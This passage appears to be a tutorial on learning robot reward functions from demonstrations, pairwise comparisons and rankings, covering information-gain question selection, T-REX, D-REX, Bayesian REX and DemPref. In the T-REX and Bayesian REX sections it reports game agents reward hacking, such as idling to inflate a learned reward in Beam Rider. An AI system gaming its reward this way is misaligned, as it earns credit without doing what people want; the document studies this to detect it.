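The upper line averages over the possible answers, and the lower line averages over the candidate weights. The lower line shows why the criterion avoids the flaw. H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. H(answer | w) is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, so it measures how hard the person finds the choice. A good question has a high H(answer) and a low H(answer | w).

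When the robot asks for a comparison of (0,1) and (1,0), its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. If the person's weights are known, the remaining uncertainty is 0.527 bits for A or C and 1 bit for B. The average of these, weighted by the belief after the demonstration, is 0.706 bits, so the information gain is 1 − 0.706, or about 0.29 bits. For two identical trajectories, the uncertainty is 1 bit whether or not the weights are known, so the gain is 0.

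| Pair | Probability of the likelier answer | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) and (1,0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| (1,1) and (1,0) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| (1,1) and (0,0) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0 |
| (1,1) and (1,1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Volume removal also gives a score of 0.21 to the useless comparison of (1,1) with (0,0), because the person might answer wrongly by mistake and the robot cannot be sure of the answer. Information gain subtracts the uncertainty that comes from such mistakes.

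When the weights can take any value, the robot averages over samples from its belief, as in Bayesian IRL. The amount of computation then grows at the same rate for information gain and volume removal, so the two need about the same amount.

In their 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues stated that choosing questions greedily would come close to the best possible sequence. In their 2020 paper, they say that information gain has no such guarantee, because the theorem they would need requires a property that information gain lacks when later questions depend on earlier answers.

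### Questions that people can answer

A question can be ideal in theory even though nobody could answer it. Bıyık and colleagues show this with the example of a robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal can lead the robot to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because that splits the range in half. A choice between 2 and 8 also splits the range in half, and most people would have a preference.

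They tested both criteria on simulated people in four tasks: an abstract control problem, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each of 100 random sets of true weights, the robot chose its questions from 500,000 candidate pairs. When it chose by information gain, the learned weights aligned with the true ones after fewer questions in all four tasks, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. The test favoured this method because the simulated people answered according to the same choice model that the robot used to calculate information gain.

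The studies with real people are therefore more informative. Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 about a physical robot arm. Each person saw 30 pairs per task, 15 from each criterion, in random order and without knowing which criterion had chosen each pair. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. They also reported that they could not tell the two trajectories apart in fewer of the information-gain pairs, although this difference was statistically significant only for driving and tossing. In those two tasks, they then saw the behaviour each learned reward produced, and on average they preferred the behaviour learned with information gain. The samples are small, but this final test is a good one because people judged the resulting behaviour and not just the questions.

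Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, whose work Bıyık and colleagues cite, found that easy questions may lead people to think the robot has not understood what it has already learned.

Another way to help people is to let them say that two trajectories are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues add a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person can reliably notice:

P(ξ₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(ξ₂) − R(ξ₁)))

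P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(ξ₁ preferred) · P(ξ₂ preferred)

With δ = 0, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. With δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, a person with weights B calls (0,1) and (1,0) about equal 46% of the time, and a person with weights A or C does so 22% of the time. That answer would raise the probability of B from 0.378 to 0.559, whereas the two-way question could not change it. Adding the "about equal" option raises the expected information gain from 0.29 to 0.37 bits. In the simulations, the option helped volume removal most, since identical trajectories no longer get the top score, but learning was still faster with information gain.

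### When the hard questions are the useful ones

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for asking about near-ties. They study pairs of language model responses, and their goal is a reward function that orders every pair in a fixed collection correctly. A rough estimate of the reward difference is enough to order a pair when the difference is large, but a small difference needs a precise estimate because a slight error can reverse the order.

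Zhao and Jun's method uses both the uncertainty in each pair's estimated reward difference and the size of the difference itself. It distributes questions among the pairs to minimize the largest ratio of uncertainty to size. Standard experimental designs use only the uncertainty, so they may repeat questions about a pair whose order is already clear. On real preference data and synthetic data, Zhao and Jun's algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods.

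The two goals usually differ, so this rarely conflicts with the advice to ask easy questions. A robot carrying a cup loses almost nothing by confusing two nearly equal paths. Settling near-ties also takes many answers. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 0.1, a person picks the better option 52.5% of the time. If the robot asked about that pair alone, it would need about 1,100 independent answers before the majority was right 95% of the time. Answers about other pairs reduce this number when the pairs share features, as they do in Zhao and Jun's model. Zhao and Jun also assume that no pair is exactly tied, which rules out a person with weights B choosing between (0,1) and (1,0).

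### When to stop, and when to ask several questions at once

Every question takes up the person's time, so the robot should eventually stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost c(Q) from the information gain of each question Q. The robot asks the question with the highest net value, and stops when that value is negative.

Suppose the robot asks a question only if it expects the answer to provide more than 0.25 bits. The cup robot asks about (0,1) and (1,0), because it expects 0.29 bits from that comparison. After the answer, the best question is the same one again, but its expected gain is now 0.20 bits, so the robot stops. With a threshold of 0.15 bits, it would have asked a second time. Information theory doesn't determine the threshold, so the designer has to decide how many bits justify testing a person's patience with another question.

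The cost can also depend on the question. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues assigned a lower cost to pairs that differ mainly in one feature, reasoning that people find these easier to interpret. With this cost, the rule ended the questioning near the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal, but in their proof they treat the later questions as fixed in advance. A robot that adapts its questions can sometimes gain by continuing, because an answer may make a later question more informative than it was at the start. Two questions can therefore be worth asking together even if neither is worth asking alone.

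Generating questions can also keep people waiting. In one of their studies with a physical robot, Bıyık and colleagues needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) shortens the wait by choosing a batch of questions together. The robot then updates its belief less often, so it may need more answers in total. Filling a batch with the highest-scoring pairs works poorly because those pairs are often very similar to one another. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) addresses a similar problem by scoring each trajectory pair in a fixed set on both uncertainty and diversity. A controller trained on 20 comparisons chosen this way performed about as well as one trained on 280.

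### Changing the desk as well as the paths

A robot can only ask about trajectories it has generated. One way to generate them is to sample several candidate weights from the belief and plan the best trajectory for each. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this, then picks the pair of planned trajectories with the highest information gain.

The cup example shows where this can fail. At the roomy desk, (1,1) is a best path under A, B and C, so the planner could return the same path three times. At the cluttered desk, where (1,1) is impossible, A leads to (1,0) and C leads to (0,1), which is the pair the robot needs. Tung and colleagues therefore search over environments too. Their algorithm proposes a layout, finds the best pair of trajectories for it, and uses the information gain from that pair to decide which layout to try next. Amin and Singh separated reward functions by observing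 a person in several environments. CRED needs only pictures of the environments because the person only compares paths, so nobody has to build the layouts.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated people on each of three tasks: landing a spacecraft, carrying coffee across a table of fruit and electronics, and delivering food through city streets. The correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906, respectively. A comparison method that planned only for its average estimate of the reward, in a fixed environment, levelled off at around 0.6.

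In one study, 25 people each answered six comparisons per task with each of three methods. The figures below are medians. The random method chose from pre-generated trajectories in randomly varied environments.

| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Average belief only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, coffee | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reward correlation, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
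| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

A correlation of 0.97 after six answers is impressive, but the advantage over the random method on the coffee task was not statistically significant. The researchers had also told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, which gave them a true reward to measure against. People who are still working out their own preferences may answer less consistently.

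### Neural networks and mistaken beliefs

All the methods so far need samples from the robot's belief, which is manageable for a handful of weights but very hard for a neural network with thousands of parameters. A common substitute is to train several networks and ask about the pair on which they disagree most. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead restrict the belief to 200 directions in the space of the network's parameters. After each answer, they update the belief with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm often used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Their method trained about five times as fast as a group of five networks.

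One study compared criteria for choosing questions on 12 simulated control tasks, using five methods of representing the belief and 60 comparisons per run. Information gain was the only criterion that did at least as well as random questions with all five methods. The alternatives were disagreement and the entropy of the predicted answer. The latter is the H(answer) term of information gain without the correction for the person's own uncertainty, so it has the same weakness as volume removal.

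Despite these benefits, all the methods led to similar performance when Zhou and Biyik trained control policies on the learned rewards. The main experiments also used synthetic labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model itself. When the labels came from a crowd of human annotators, none of the methods predicted them well, which Zhou and Biyik attributed to annotators having different preferences.

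Information gain is also a reliable guide to which question to ask only if the robot's belief is roughly right. If a person neglected the laptop while demonstrating, the robot may be confident that laptop distance doesn't matter, and so expect to learn little by asking about it. Merker and colleagues guard against this with a deliberately vague prior. In simulation, this prior raised the reward of the behaviour the robot chose by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, compared with starting from the uncorrected belief.

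### Richer answers

A person can also choose the best of several trajectories. With K options, the most information an answer can give rises from 1 bit to log₂ K bits, so a choice among four could give up to 2 bits. More options don't always help, though. If the cup robot offers all four paths at once, the expected gain is 0.155 bits, about half of what it gets from (0,1) and (1,0) alone, because the options then include (1,1), which is a favourite under every candidate. Choosing among all four paths is mathematically the same as giving another demonstration, so in this example a well-chosen comparison gives almost twice as much information as a second demonstration. In a real task, a demonstration is a choice among an enormous number of trajectories and usually gives much more information than a comparison.

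*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends having people choose from many options when human labels are scarce. When labels are cheap, for instance because a language model provides them, it recommends using few options, since the effort is better spent on collecting more comparisons. The paper says that finding the best of N takes about log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of eight takes three rounds and seven comparisons.

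People can also say how strongly they prefer one trajectory over the other. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, describes a slider for this, as well as labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" for each trajectory. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses preference strength to train reward models from less data. At the cup robot's desk, a slider could distinguish someone who slightly prefers the slow path from someone who would never risk the laptop, which a single two-way answer can't do.

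## Ranking demonstrations that are not the best possible

A person can also rank existing recordings from worst to best, including their own clumsy attempts at a task. A robot can learn from these ranked demonstrations even if none of them is good enough to copy.

### Why ordinary IRL copies mistakes

Most IRL methods look for a reward function under which the demonstrations are close to the best available behaviour. If the demonstrations are poor, that function rewards poor behaviour. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) call this a critical flaw, because a robot trained this way rarely does much better than the person who taught it.

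Suppose someone finds the cup robot's arm hard to steer. They record a slow path close to the laptop (0,0), a fast path close to it (1,0) and a slow path clear of it (0,1), but never manage the fast, clear path (1,1). Speed and laptop distance each average one third over the three recordings. The maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues chooses weights that reproduce these averages, here −0.69 for each feature. A robot that optimises this reward always takes (0,0), the worst of the three recorded paths.

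Now suppose the person also ranks the paths, with (0,0) worst and (0,1) best. The ranking contains three comparisons, and the robot can apply the Bradley-Terry model to each. Starting from a uniform prior with β = 1, it gets:

| Candidate | (1,0) over (0,0) | (0,1) over (0,0) | (0,1) over (1,0) | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2,0) | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.052 | 0.074 |
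| B (1,1) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.267 | 0.378 |
| C (0,2) | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.388 | 0.548 |

The ranking of three mediocre paths led the robot to the same beliefs it reached in the previous section, after the person demonstrated (1,1) and then preferred (0,1) to (1,0). Any linear reward that fits the ranking has positive weights on both features, so (1,1) is the best path even though nobody demonstrated it here.

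Multiplying the three probabilities slightly overstates the evidence, because in a consistent ranking the third comparison follows from the other two. The Plackett-Luce model avoids this by treating the ranking as two choices, first the best of the three paths and then the better of the remaining two. It gives beliefs of 0.118, 0.388 and 0.494. The methods below use separate pairs, which are simpler to train on.

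Rankings also help when the demonstrator is perfect. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives an example with three actions, one good, one poor and one disastrous. An expert always takes the good action, so a reward function that treats the other two as equal fits the demonstrations perfectly. If the good action later stops working, a robot using that reward function has no reason to prefer the poor action to the disastrous one. From a ranking of all three outcomes, the robot can learn that the poor action is better.

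The same paper estimates how quickly ranked pairs reduce reward ambiguity. If the reward is linear, the answers are correct and the pairs are random, each pair eliminates about half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so seven pairs eliminate 99%. Real rankings are less efficient because their pairs overlap. Twelve demonstrations form 66 pairs but can be ordered in only about 479 million ways, so the ranking carries at most 29 bits.

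### T-REX

Brown, Goo and colleagues built an algorithm called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) to learn from such rankings. It works as follows:

1. Pick two demonstrations at random from the ranked list.
2. Cut a short stretch from each, typically 50 to 100 steps long, and label the stretch from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one.
3. Use a neural network to assign a reward to every state, and add up the rewards in each stretch.
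4. Adjust the network to make the labelled answer more probable under the Bradley-Terry model.
5. After thousands of such pairs, freeze the network and train a policy on its rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The fourth step minimises a ranking loss, summed over the sampled pairs:

Loss = −Σ log [ exp(R(better)) / (exp(R(better)) + exp(R(worse))) ]

An all-zero reward gives every answer a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 per pair. Any reward function that orders the pairs correctly has a lower loss, which rules out the trivial solution that Ng and Russell struggled with.

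Sampling short stretches turns a dozen demonstrations into thousands of training examples, but some labels will be wrong because a poor run can contain a good moment. In most of the Atari games, the researchers required the stretch from the better run to start no earlier than the stretch from the worse one. Otherwise, the network might compare the opening of a good game with the later stages of a bad one.

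T-REX doesn't require a record of the demonstrator's actions, and it does no planning until it has learned the reward. The person gives all their input at the start.

### What T-REX achieved

The researchers tested T-REX on three simulated walking robots and eight Atari games. They ranked demonstrations from partly trained agents by true score but did not give T-REX the scores. For the robots, they added a standard penalty on effort to the learned reward, though this penalty alone did not make a robot walk.

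They compared T-REX with two methods that imitate the demonstrator. BCO infers the demonstrator's actions from the recorded states and copies them. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The figures below are average distances travelled for the robots and average scores for the Atari games.

| Task | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
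| HalfCheetah (worst 9 runs) | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Hopper (worst 9 runs) | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Ant (worst 40 runs) | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
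| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

In Hopper, T-REX learned from nine demonstrations that never got past 3.7, yet it came within about 5% of the 15.9 travelled by an agent trained on the true reward. It also beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight Atari games. The Atari scores overstate its typical performance, though, because each is the best of three training runs.

The method also failed on some tasks. In Ant, the learned reward tracked the true one only weakly, and the robot travelled less than a seventh as far as the best demonstration. In Hero, which involves exploring a maze, the agent scored nothing. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side clearly won. Even a high score does not prove that the learned reward is right. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, and the agent scored well by repeatedly luring an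 enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations.

Real rankings contain mistakes. In Hopper, T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Crowd workers also compared the Atari demonstrations, casting six votes per pair. The majority agreed with the true score on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The share of correct pairs did not predict success on its own. T-REX did as well on Beam Rider, with 63% correct, as it had with rankings by true score, but on Enduro, with 59% correct, it fell from 587 points to almost zero.

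In another test, the rankings needed no human judgement. The researchers assumed that an agent improves as it trains, so they ranked its later runs above its earlier ones. On most of the walking tasks, this worked about as well as ranking by the true score.

### D-REX makes its own ranking

Often the only demonstrations available are unranked and of similar quality. Brown and colleagues developed D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) for this case. It deliberately makes worse versions of the demonstrations. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, a step called behavioural cloning, then runs the copy many times, replacing some of its actions with random ones. In the Atari experiments, the share of random actions ranged from 2% to 100% over five levels, with 20 runs at each. D-REX ranks runs with fewer random actions above runs with more, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

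This only works if the copy is clearly better than random behaviour and more noise makes it steadily worse. Suppose the copy takes the best action with probability q, and noise replaces a share ε of its actions with random ones. If there are many possible actions, the expected share of mistakes is about 1 − q(1 − ε). For a copy that is right 60% of the time, mistakes rise from 40% without noise to 70% at ε = 0.5, and to nearly 100% at ε = 1. This calculation doesn't account for how much each mistake lowers performance. In tests on two walking robots and seven Atari games, performance fell almost steadily as noise increased.

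A consistent bad habit can break the assumption. Suppose the person always carries the cup close past the laptop, and random movements tend to push the arm away from the laptop. The noisier runs would then stay farther from the laptop, and D-REX would learn that distance is bad. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises the general concern that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks.

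D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, again counting the best of three training runs. It scored 94.7 in Breakout, against 59 for the best demonstration, and 247.9 in Enduro, against 134. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14.

Because better players usually survive longer, the network might have learned only to reward survival. To check, the researchers trained an agent on a constant reward of 1 per step. It scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, where an agent can survive by doing nothing, so D-REX had learned to reward more than survival. But in Beam Rider, the agent trained on the constant reward scored 5,584 points, compared with 7,220 for D-REX, which suggests that an agent can earn much of that score with little knowledge of what the player wanted.

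D-REX also had some human help in the Atari games. Without it, some agents stayed at the start screen and collected a small reward for every moment there. The researchers therefore added four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them last. This is a sensible fix, but it relies on a person knowing that doing nothing is bad.

### Bayesian REX and the risk of a bad guess

T-REX and D-REX each produce a single reward function and don't measure how uncertain it is. Bayesian IRL does measure uncertainty, but its repeated planning makes it far too slow for an Atari game. Brown and colleagues estimate that a single sample would take more than ten hours on a powerful graphics processor.

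Their alternative, Bayesian REX, replaces the likelihood of the person's actions with the likelihood of the ranking:

P(w | ranking) ∝ P(w) · Π exp(β·w·Φ(better)) / [exp(β·w·Φ(better)) + exp(β·w·Φ(worse))]

The product is over all ranked pairs, and Φ is the list of a demonstration's feature totals. The formula does not require optimal behaviour. To test a new set of weights, the computer multiplies them by totals it has already stored. With 66 ranked pairs, an ordinary laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

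The features come from a neural network. The researchers first train it on the rankings and on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next frame or how far apart in time two frames are. They then freeze all but its last layer, which leaves 64 weights to infer. Inferring so few weights is fast, but the approach relies on the frozen features including whatever the person cares about.

The samples also make it possible to check a policy before relying on it. The computer estimates the policy's average feature totals and multiplies them by each sampled set of weights to get a range of possible rewards. The 5th percentile of that range is a cautious lower bound, because under the robot's beliefs there is a 95% probability that the true reward is at least that high. With the beliefs from the ranking above, the cup robot's path (0,1) has an average reward of 1.47 but a 5th percentile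 of 0, because there is a 7.4% chance that the person cares only about speed. The path (1,1) has a reward of 2 under every candidate, so its lower bound is 2.

In Beam Rider, this bound exposed a case of reward hacking, or earning a high learned reward without doing what the person wants. An agent that did nothing survived until the simulator stopped it after 99,994 steps. Its average predicted reward was 102.5, almost twice that of a competent agent, but its true score was zero. Its lower bound was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the competent agent. The demonstrations did not settle whether each idle step was slightly good or slightly bad, and this small uncertainty added up over the many steps.

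In Breakout, the same check ranked two agents in the wrong order. An agent trained on the most probable reward function scored 401, far above the best demonstration's 32, but its lower bound was −370. An agent that never released the ball scored zero and had a lower bound of 1.0. The researchers suggest that the successful agent looked risky because it hit upper layers of bricks that no demonstration had reached. A policy can therefore have a low bound because it is bad or only because it reaches situations that the demonstrations did not.

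Ordinary Bayesian IRL did significantly better than Bayesian REX in small grid worlds with more than five optimal demonstrations, but Bayesian REX always did better when the demonstrations were suboptimal and ranked.

### Learning from recordings alone

All three methods so far train the final policy by trial and error in a simulator. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) trains it on recorded play instead. The researchers work with the games company Electronic Arts, where developers may have many recordings of players of very different skill but no reward function. TROFI learns a T-REX reward from a ranked sample of the recordings and uses it to label every recorded step. It then trains a policy on the labelled data, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions.

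On 12 standard datasets of simulated walking robots, TROFI's scores totalled 1,017, against 992 for the same training method with the true reward and 583 for behavioural cloning. It would be surprising if a learned reward really were better than the true one. Sestini and colleagues suggest that the learned reward makes long-term value easier to estimate, and in a supporting experiment, rescaling the true reward improved performance. The comparison also favours TROFI because they chose the best share of ranked recordings separately for each dataset. If TROFI ranks 5% of the recordings in every dataset, its total is 963, slightly below the true reward's. That is still very good, since 5% can mean as few as ten recordings.

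Other results show less about the learned reward. In a 3D city game, TROFI scored 34.5 and the true reward 34.4, but a constant reward scored 33.1, so this dataset hardly tests whether the reward is right. On tasks with a robot hand, behavioural cloning scored 707 in total, while TROFI scored 128 and the true reward only 124, so the weakness there is in the policy training. The rankings also came from true scores rather than from people. Swapping the positions of 20% of the ranked recordings only lowered one score from 92.5 to 90.0.

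### Several flawed demonstrators and no ranking

Sometimes no ranking is possible because the demonstrators are good at different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask instead for an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. They keep every reward function that satisfies

best achievable reward − demonstrator k's reward ≤ εₖ

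for all demonstrators k. The limit εₖ is an input that somebody has to supply.

In the cup example, suppose one person always takes (1,0), another always takes (0,1), and each falls short of the best path by at most 1. The robot rejects A because the second person would fall short by 2, and it rejects C because the first person would fall short by more than 1. Under B, both fall short by exactly 1, so B is the only candidate left, even though neither person showed the best path or did better than the other.

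Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible reward set. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set exactly when the new demonstrator's shortfall exceeds the new limit under at least one reward function still in the set. They also prove that demonstrators who are all far from optimal can identify the right set if together they cover enough different behaviour.

In one test, agents had to cross a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The language model trained on their responses preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. With the maximum-entropy method,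 it did so 32% of the time on average, which is worse than chance.

Kim and colleagues also construct a case in which T-REX's loss gives all the reward to a mediocre action, although one demonstrator is perfect. The case is rather artificial, since it compares the perfect demonstrator and two mediocre ones only with a bad one, never with each other. Adding the missing comparisons makes the same loss give all the reward to the best action. The example shows that incomplete comparisons can produce the wrong reward, but it does not show that full rankings fail.

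The weak point of their own method is that its results depend on how the limits are set. If both limits in the cup example were 2, all three candidates would remain, and if both were 0.5, none would. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance, but they acknowledge that finding a more principled way to choose them is an open problem.

### When the robot can trust its extrapolation

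The D-REX paper gives a condition that guarantees a learned policy will beat the demonstrations on average:

best possible total reward − average total reward of the demonstrations > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here d is the largest difference in any feature total between the learned policy and the best one, e is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and γ is the discount factor. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrations are bad, because there is more room for improvement. But it is very sensitive to errors in the reward. With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies e by 200. Since e covers every state, including those no demonstration reached, nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward.

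Suppose the person carries the cup past the laptop at distances of 5, 10 and 15 centimetres, and ranks the widest path best. A path at 20 centimetres would probably be better still, because the person has preferred each increase so far. At 60 centimetres, the cup might be over the edge of the desk. A linear reward would still score that path four times as high as the one at 15 centimetres, and a neural network could give it almost any value. The ranking fits a reward that keeps rising with distance just as well as one that peaks at 20 centimetres and then falls.

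Extrapolation is best supported when the new behaviour has more of a quality that already separated good demonstrations from bad ones, in situations similar to those the person ranked. Further from the demonstrations, the predicted reward depends on the form of reward function the designer chose, and with a neural network it is largely a guess. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it searches for whatever the network scores most highly. *Imitating the Imperfect* makes a related criticism of T-REX and D-REX, which keep the reward fixed while the agent moves into states the demonstrations never covered.

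The person can replace the guess with evidence by ranking what the robot does next. In Breakout, the Bayesian REX researchers added two recordings, one of the high-scoring agent and one of the agent that never released the ball. They ranked the first above all twelve demonstrations and the second below them. The high-scoring agent's lower bound rose from −370 to 289, and the other agent's fell from 1.0 to −13.5.

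## Combining demonstrations and comparisons in one estimate

The cup robot has already combined a demonstration with a comparison. The demonstration, of the fast path clear of the laptop, left A (speed only) and C (laptop distance only) tied, and the comparison put C ahead. In larger tasks, someone also has to decide which source to collect first and how much to trust each one.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

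Jeon and colleagues describe different sources in the same way, as choices a person makes, in a framework they call reward-rational choice. A designer specifies the options the person was choosing from and a rule that turns each option into robot behaviour. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories the robot showed, while in a demonstration they are all the trajectories the person could have produced.

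The same method covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice. Suppose the person switches the robot off while the cup is moving toward the laptop. Switching it off gives the path so far followed by standing still, while doing nothing would have let the robot complete its path. The robot can therefore treat the event as a comparison in which the person preferred the first path to the second.

Each piece of feedback now has a probability under each candidate reward, so the robot can multiply these probabilities together. For a demonstration ξ₀ and a comparison in which the person prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂, the joint formula is

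P(w | both) ∝ P(w) · exp(β₁·R(ξ₀)) / Σ exp(β₁·R(ξ)) · exp(β₂·R(ξ₁)) / [exp(β₂·R(ξ₁)) + exp(β₂·R(ξ₂))]

The sum covers every trajectory ξ the person could have demonstrated. β₁ is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations, and β₂ is the coefficient for comparisons. They are separate because someone can be clumsy at steering a robot arm and still be good at comparing two recordings. Multiplying the terms assumes that the two pieces of feedback are independent given the person's weights. With both coefficients at 1, the formula gives the cup robot the same beliefs as the two separate updates did, and the order of multiplication makes no difference.

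Jeon and colleagues worked through one example with a simulated robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A designer's written reward, which worked in two training environments, ruled out many of them, but the rest still led to different behaviour in two new environments. After they added one trajectory that the person had improved and one comparison, all the remaining candidates led to the same behaviour in all four environments. The feedback was free of mistakes, so the example shows the best case for how well the sources can complement each other.

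### DemPref

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced a method called DemPref that uses demonstrations for a rough first estimate and comparisons to refine it. Bıyık and colleagues later extended it to choose questions by information gain. The extended version works as follows:

1. The person gives one or more demonstrations.
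2. The robot turns them into an initial belief about the weights.
3. The robot asks the comparison with the highest information gain, minus its cost, and updates its belief with the answer.
4. It repeats step 3 until no question is worth its cost.

Step 2 uses a shortcut:

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(w) · exp(β₁·w·Φ)

Φ is the list of feature totals over all the demonstrations. The belief uses only the numerator of the demonstration term in the joint formula and leaves out the sum over alternatives. Leaving out the sum makes the belief very quick to compute, but the robot no longer accounts for what else the person could have done. Suppose every available path across a desk is fast. Under the full formula, the robot learns nothing about speed from a demonstration there, because speed adds the same amount to every option and cancels. Without the sum, the robot raises the weight on speed anyway.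 Later comparisons can correct this if some of them include a slow path.

The 2019 version also includes the demonstration in each question, and the person ranks it with two new trajectories. If they rank one of the new ones first, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. Every question therefore contains at least one reasonable trajectory. Otherwise, the search for a good pair can get stuck on two useless trajectories, especially for a robot with many joints.

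### Why demonstrations come first

Bıyık and colleagues give a theorem about the order. It says that collecting demonstrations before asking questions provides at least as much information about the weights as doing it the other way round. The proof starts by splitting the total information into two parts:

I(w; demonstrations and answers) = I(w; demonstrations) + I(w; answers | demonstrations)

I is the information, in bits, that the data provides about the weights. The first part is the same whether the person gives the demonstrations before or after the questions. The second part depends on which questions the robot asks. A robot that has already seen the demonstrations can ask about what they left uncertain. It could also ask the same questions as a robot that asks first, so it should learn at least as much.

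The theorem assumes that people follow the Boltzmann choice rule when they demonstrate, and that they would give the same demonstrations whatever the robot had asked them beforehand. The second assumption could easily fail. Someone who has just answered ten questions about laptops may take more care around the laptop when they demonstrate.

The proof also has a gap. It holds for a single question, but DemPref picks each question greedily, and a series of greedy choices can be worse than another series. The theorem therefore gives a strong reason to expect demonstrations to work best when they come first, but doesn't prove that they always will.

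Bıyık and colleagues simulated a robot that received one ideal demonstration and 15 comparisons in each of four tasks, with 100 random sets of true weights. The learned weights were consistently but only slightly closer to the true ones when the demonstration came first. Leaving out the demonstration made a much bigger difference, particularly in the first few questions. The order would make no difference for the cup robot, because (0,1) against (1,0) is the best first question whatever the person demonstrates.

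Jeon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They let a simulated robot in grid worlds choose at each of ten steps whether to request a demonstration or a comparison. Demonstrations were the better choice early, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later. Using both led to lower regret than demonstrations alone, and reached low regret in fewer steps than comparisons alone. However, the simulated people never made mistakes. A perfect demonstration rules out many rewards because it is better than every alternative, and a clumsy one would rule out far fewer.

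### One demonstration, or several

Bıyık and colleagues measured how many comparisons a demonstration replaces in three simulated tasks. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, the robot learned the weights about as well as it did with 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a task with the Fetch robot's arm.

More demonstrations did not always help. Three demonstrations were clearly better than one in the landing task, but in the driving task they were better only during the first ten questions. In the Fetch task, three were worse than one but still better than none. Good demonstrations are harder to produce for a robot arm, and three poor ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights, which the comparisons then had to correct.

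Bıyık and colleagues also tested DemPref with 15 people and a real Fetch robot, whose arm had to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person trained the robot once with five keyboard demonstrations and Bayesian IRL, and once with DemPref, using one keyboard demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers then tested the learned rewards on new layouts. People judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref, and more of them wanted to use DemPref again, both by statistically significant margins. They did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, partly because they had to wait for each question.

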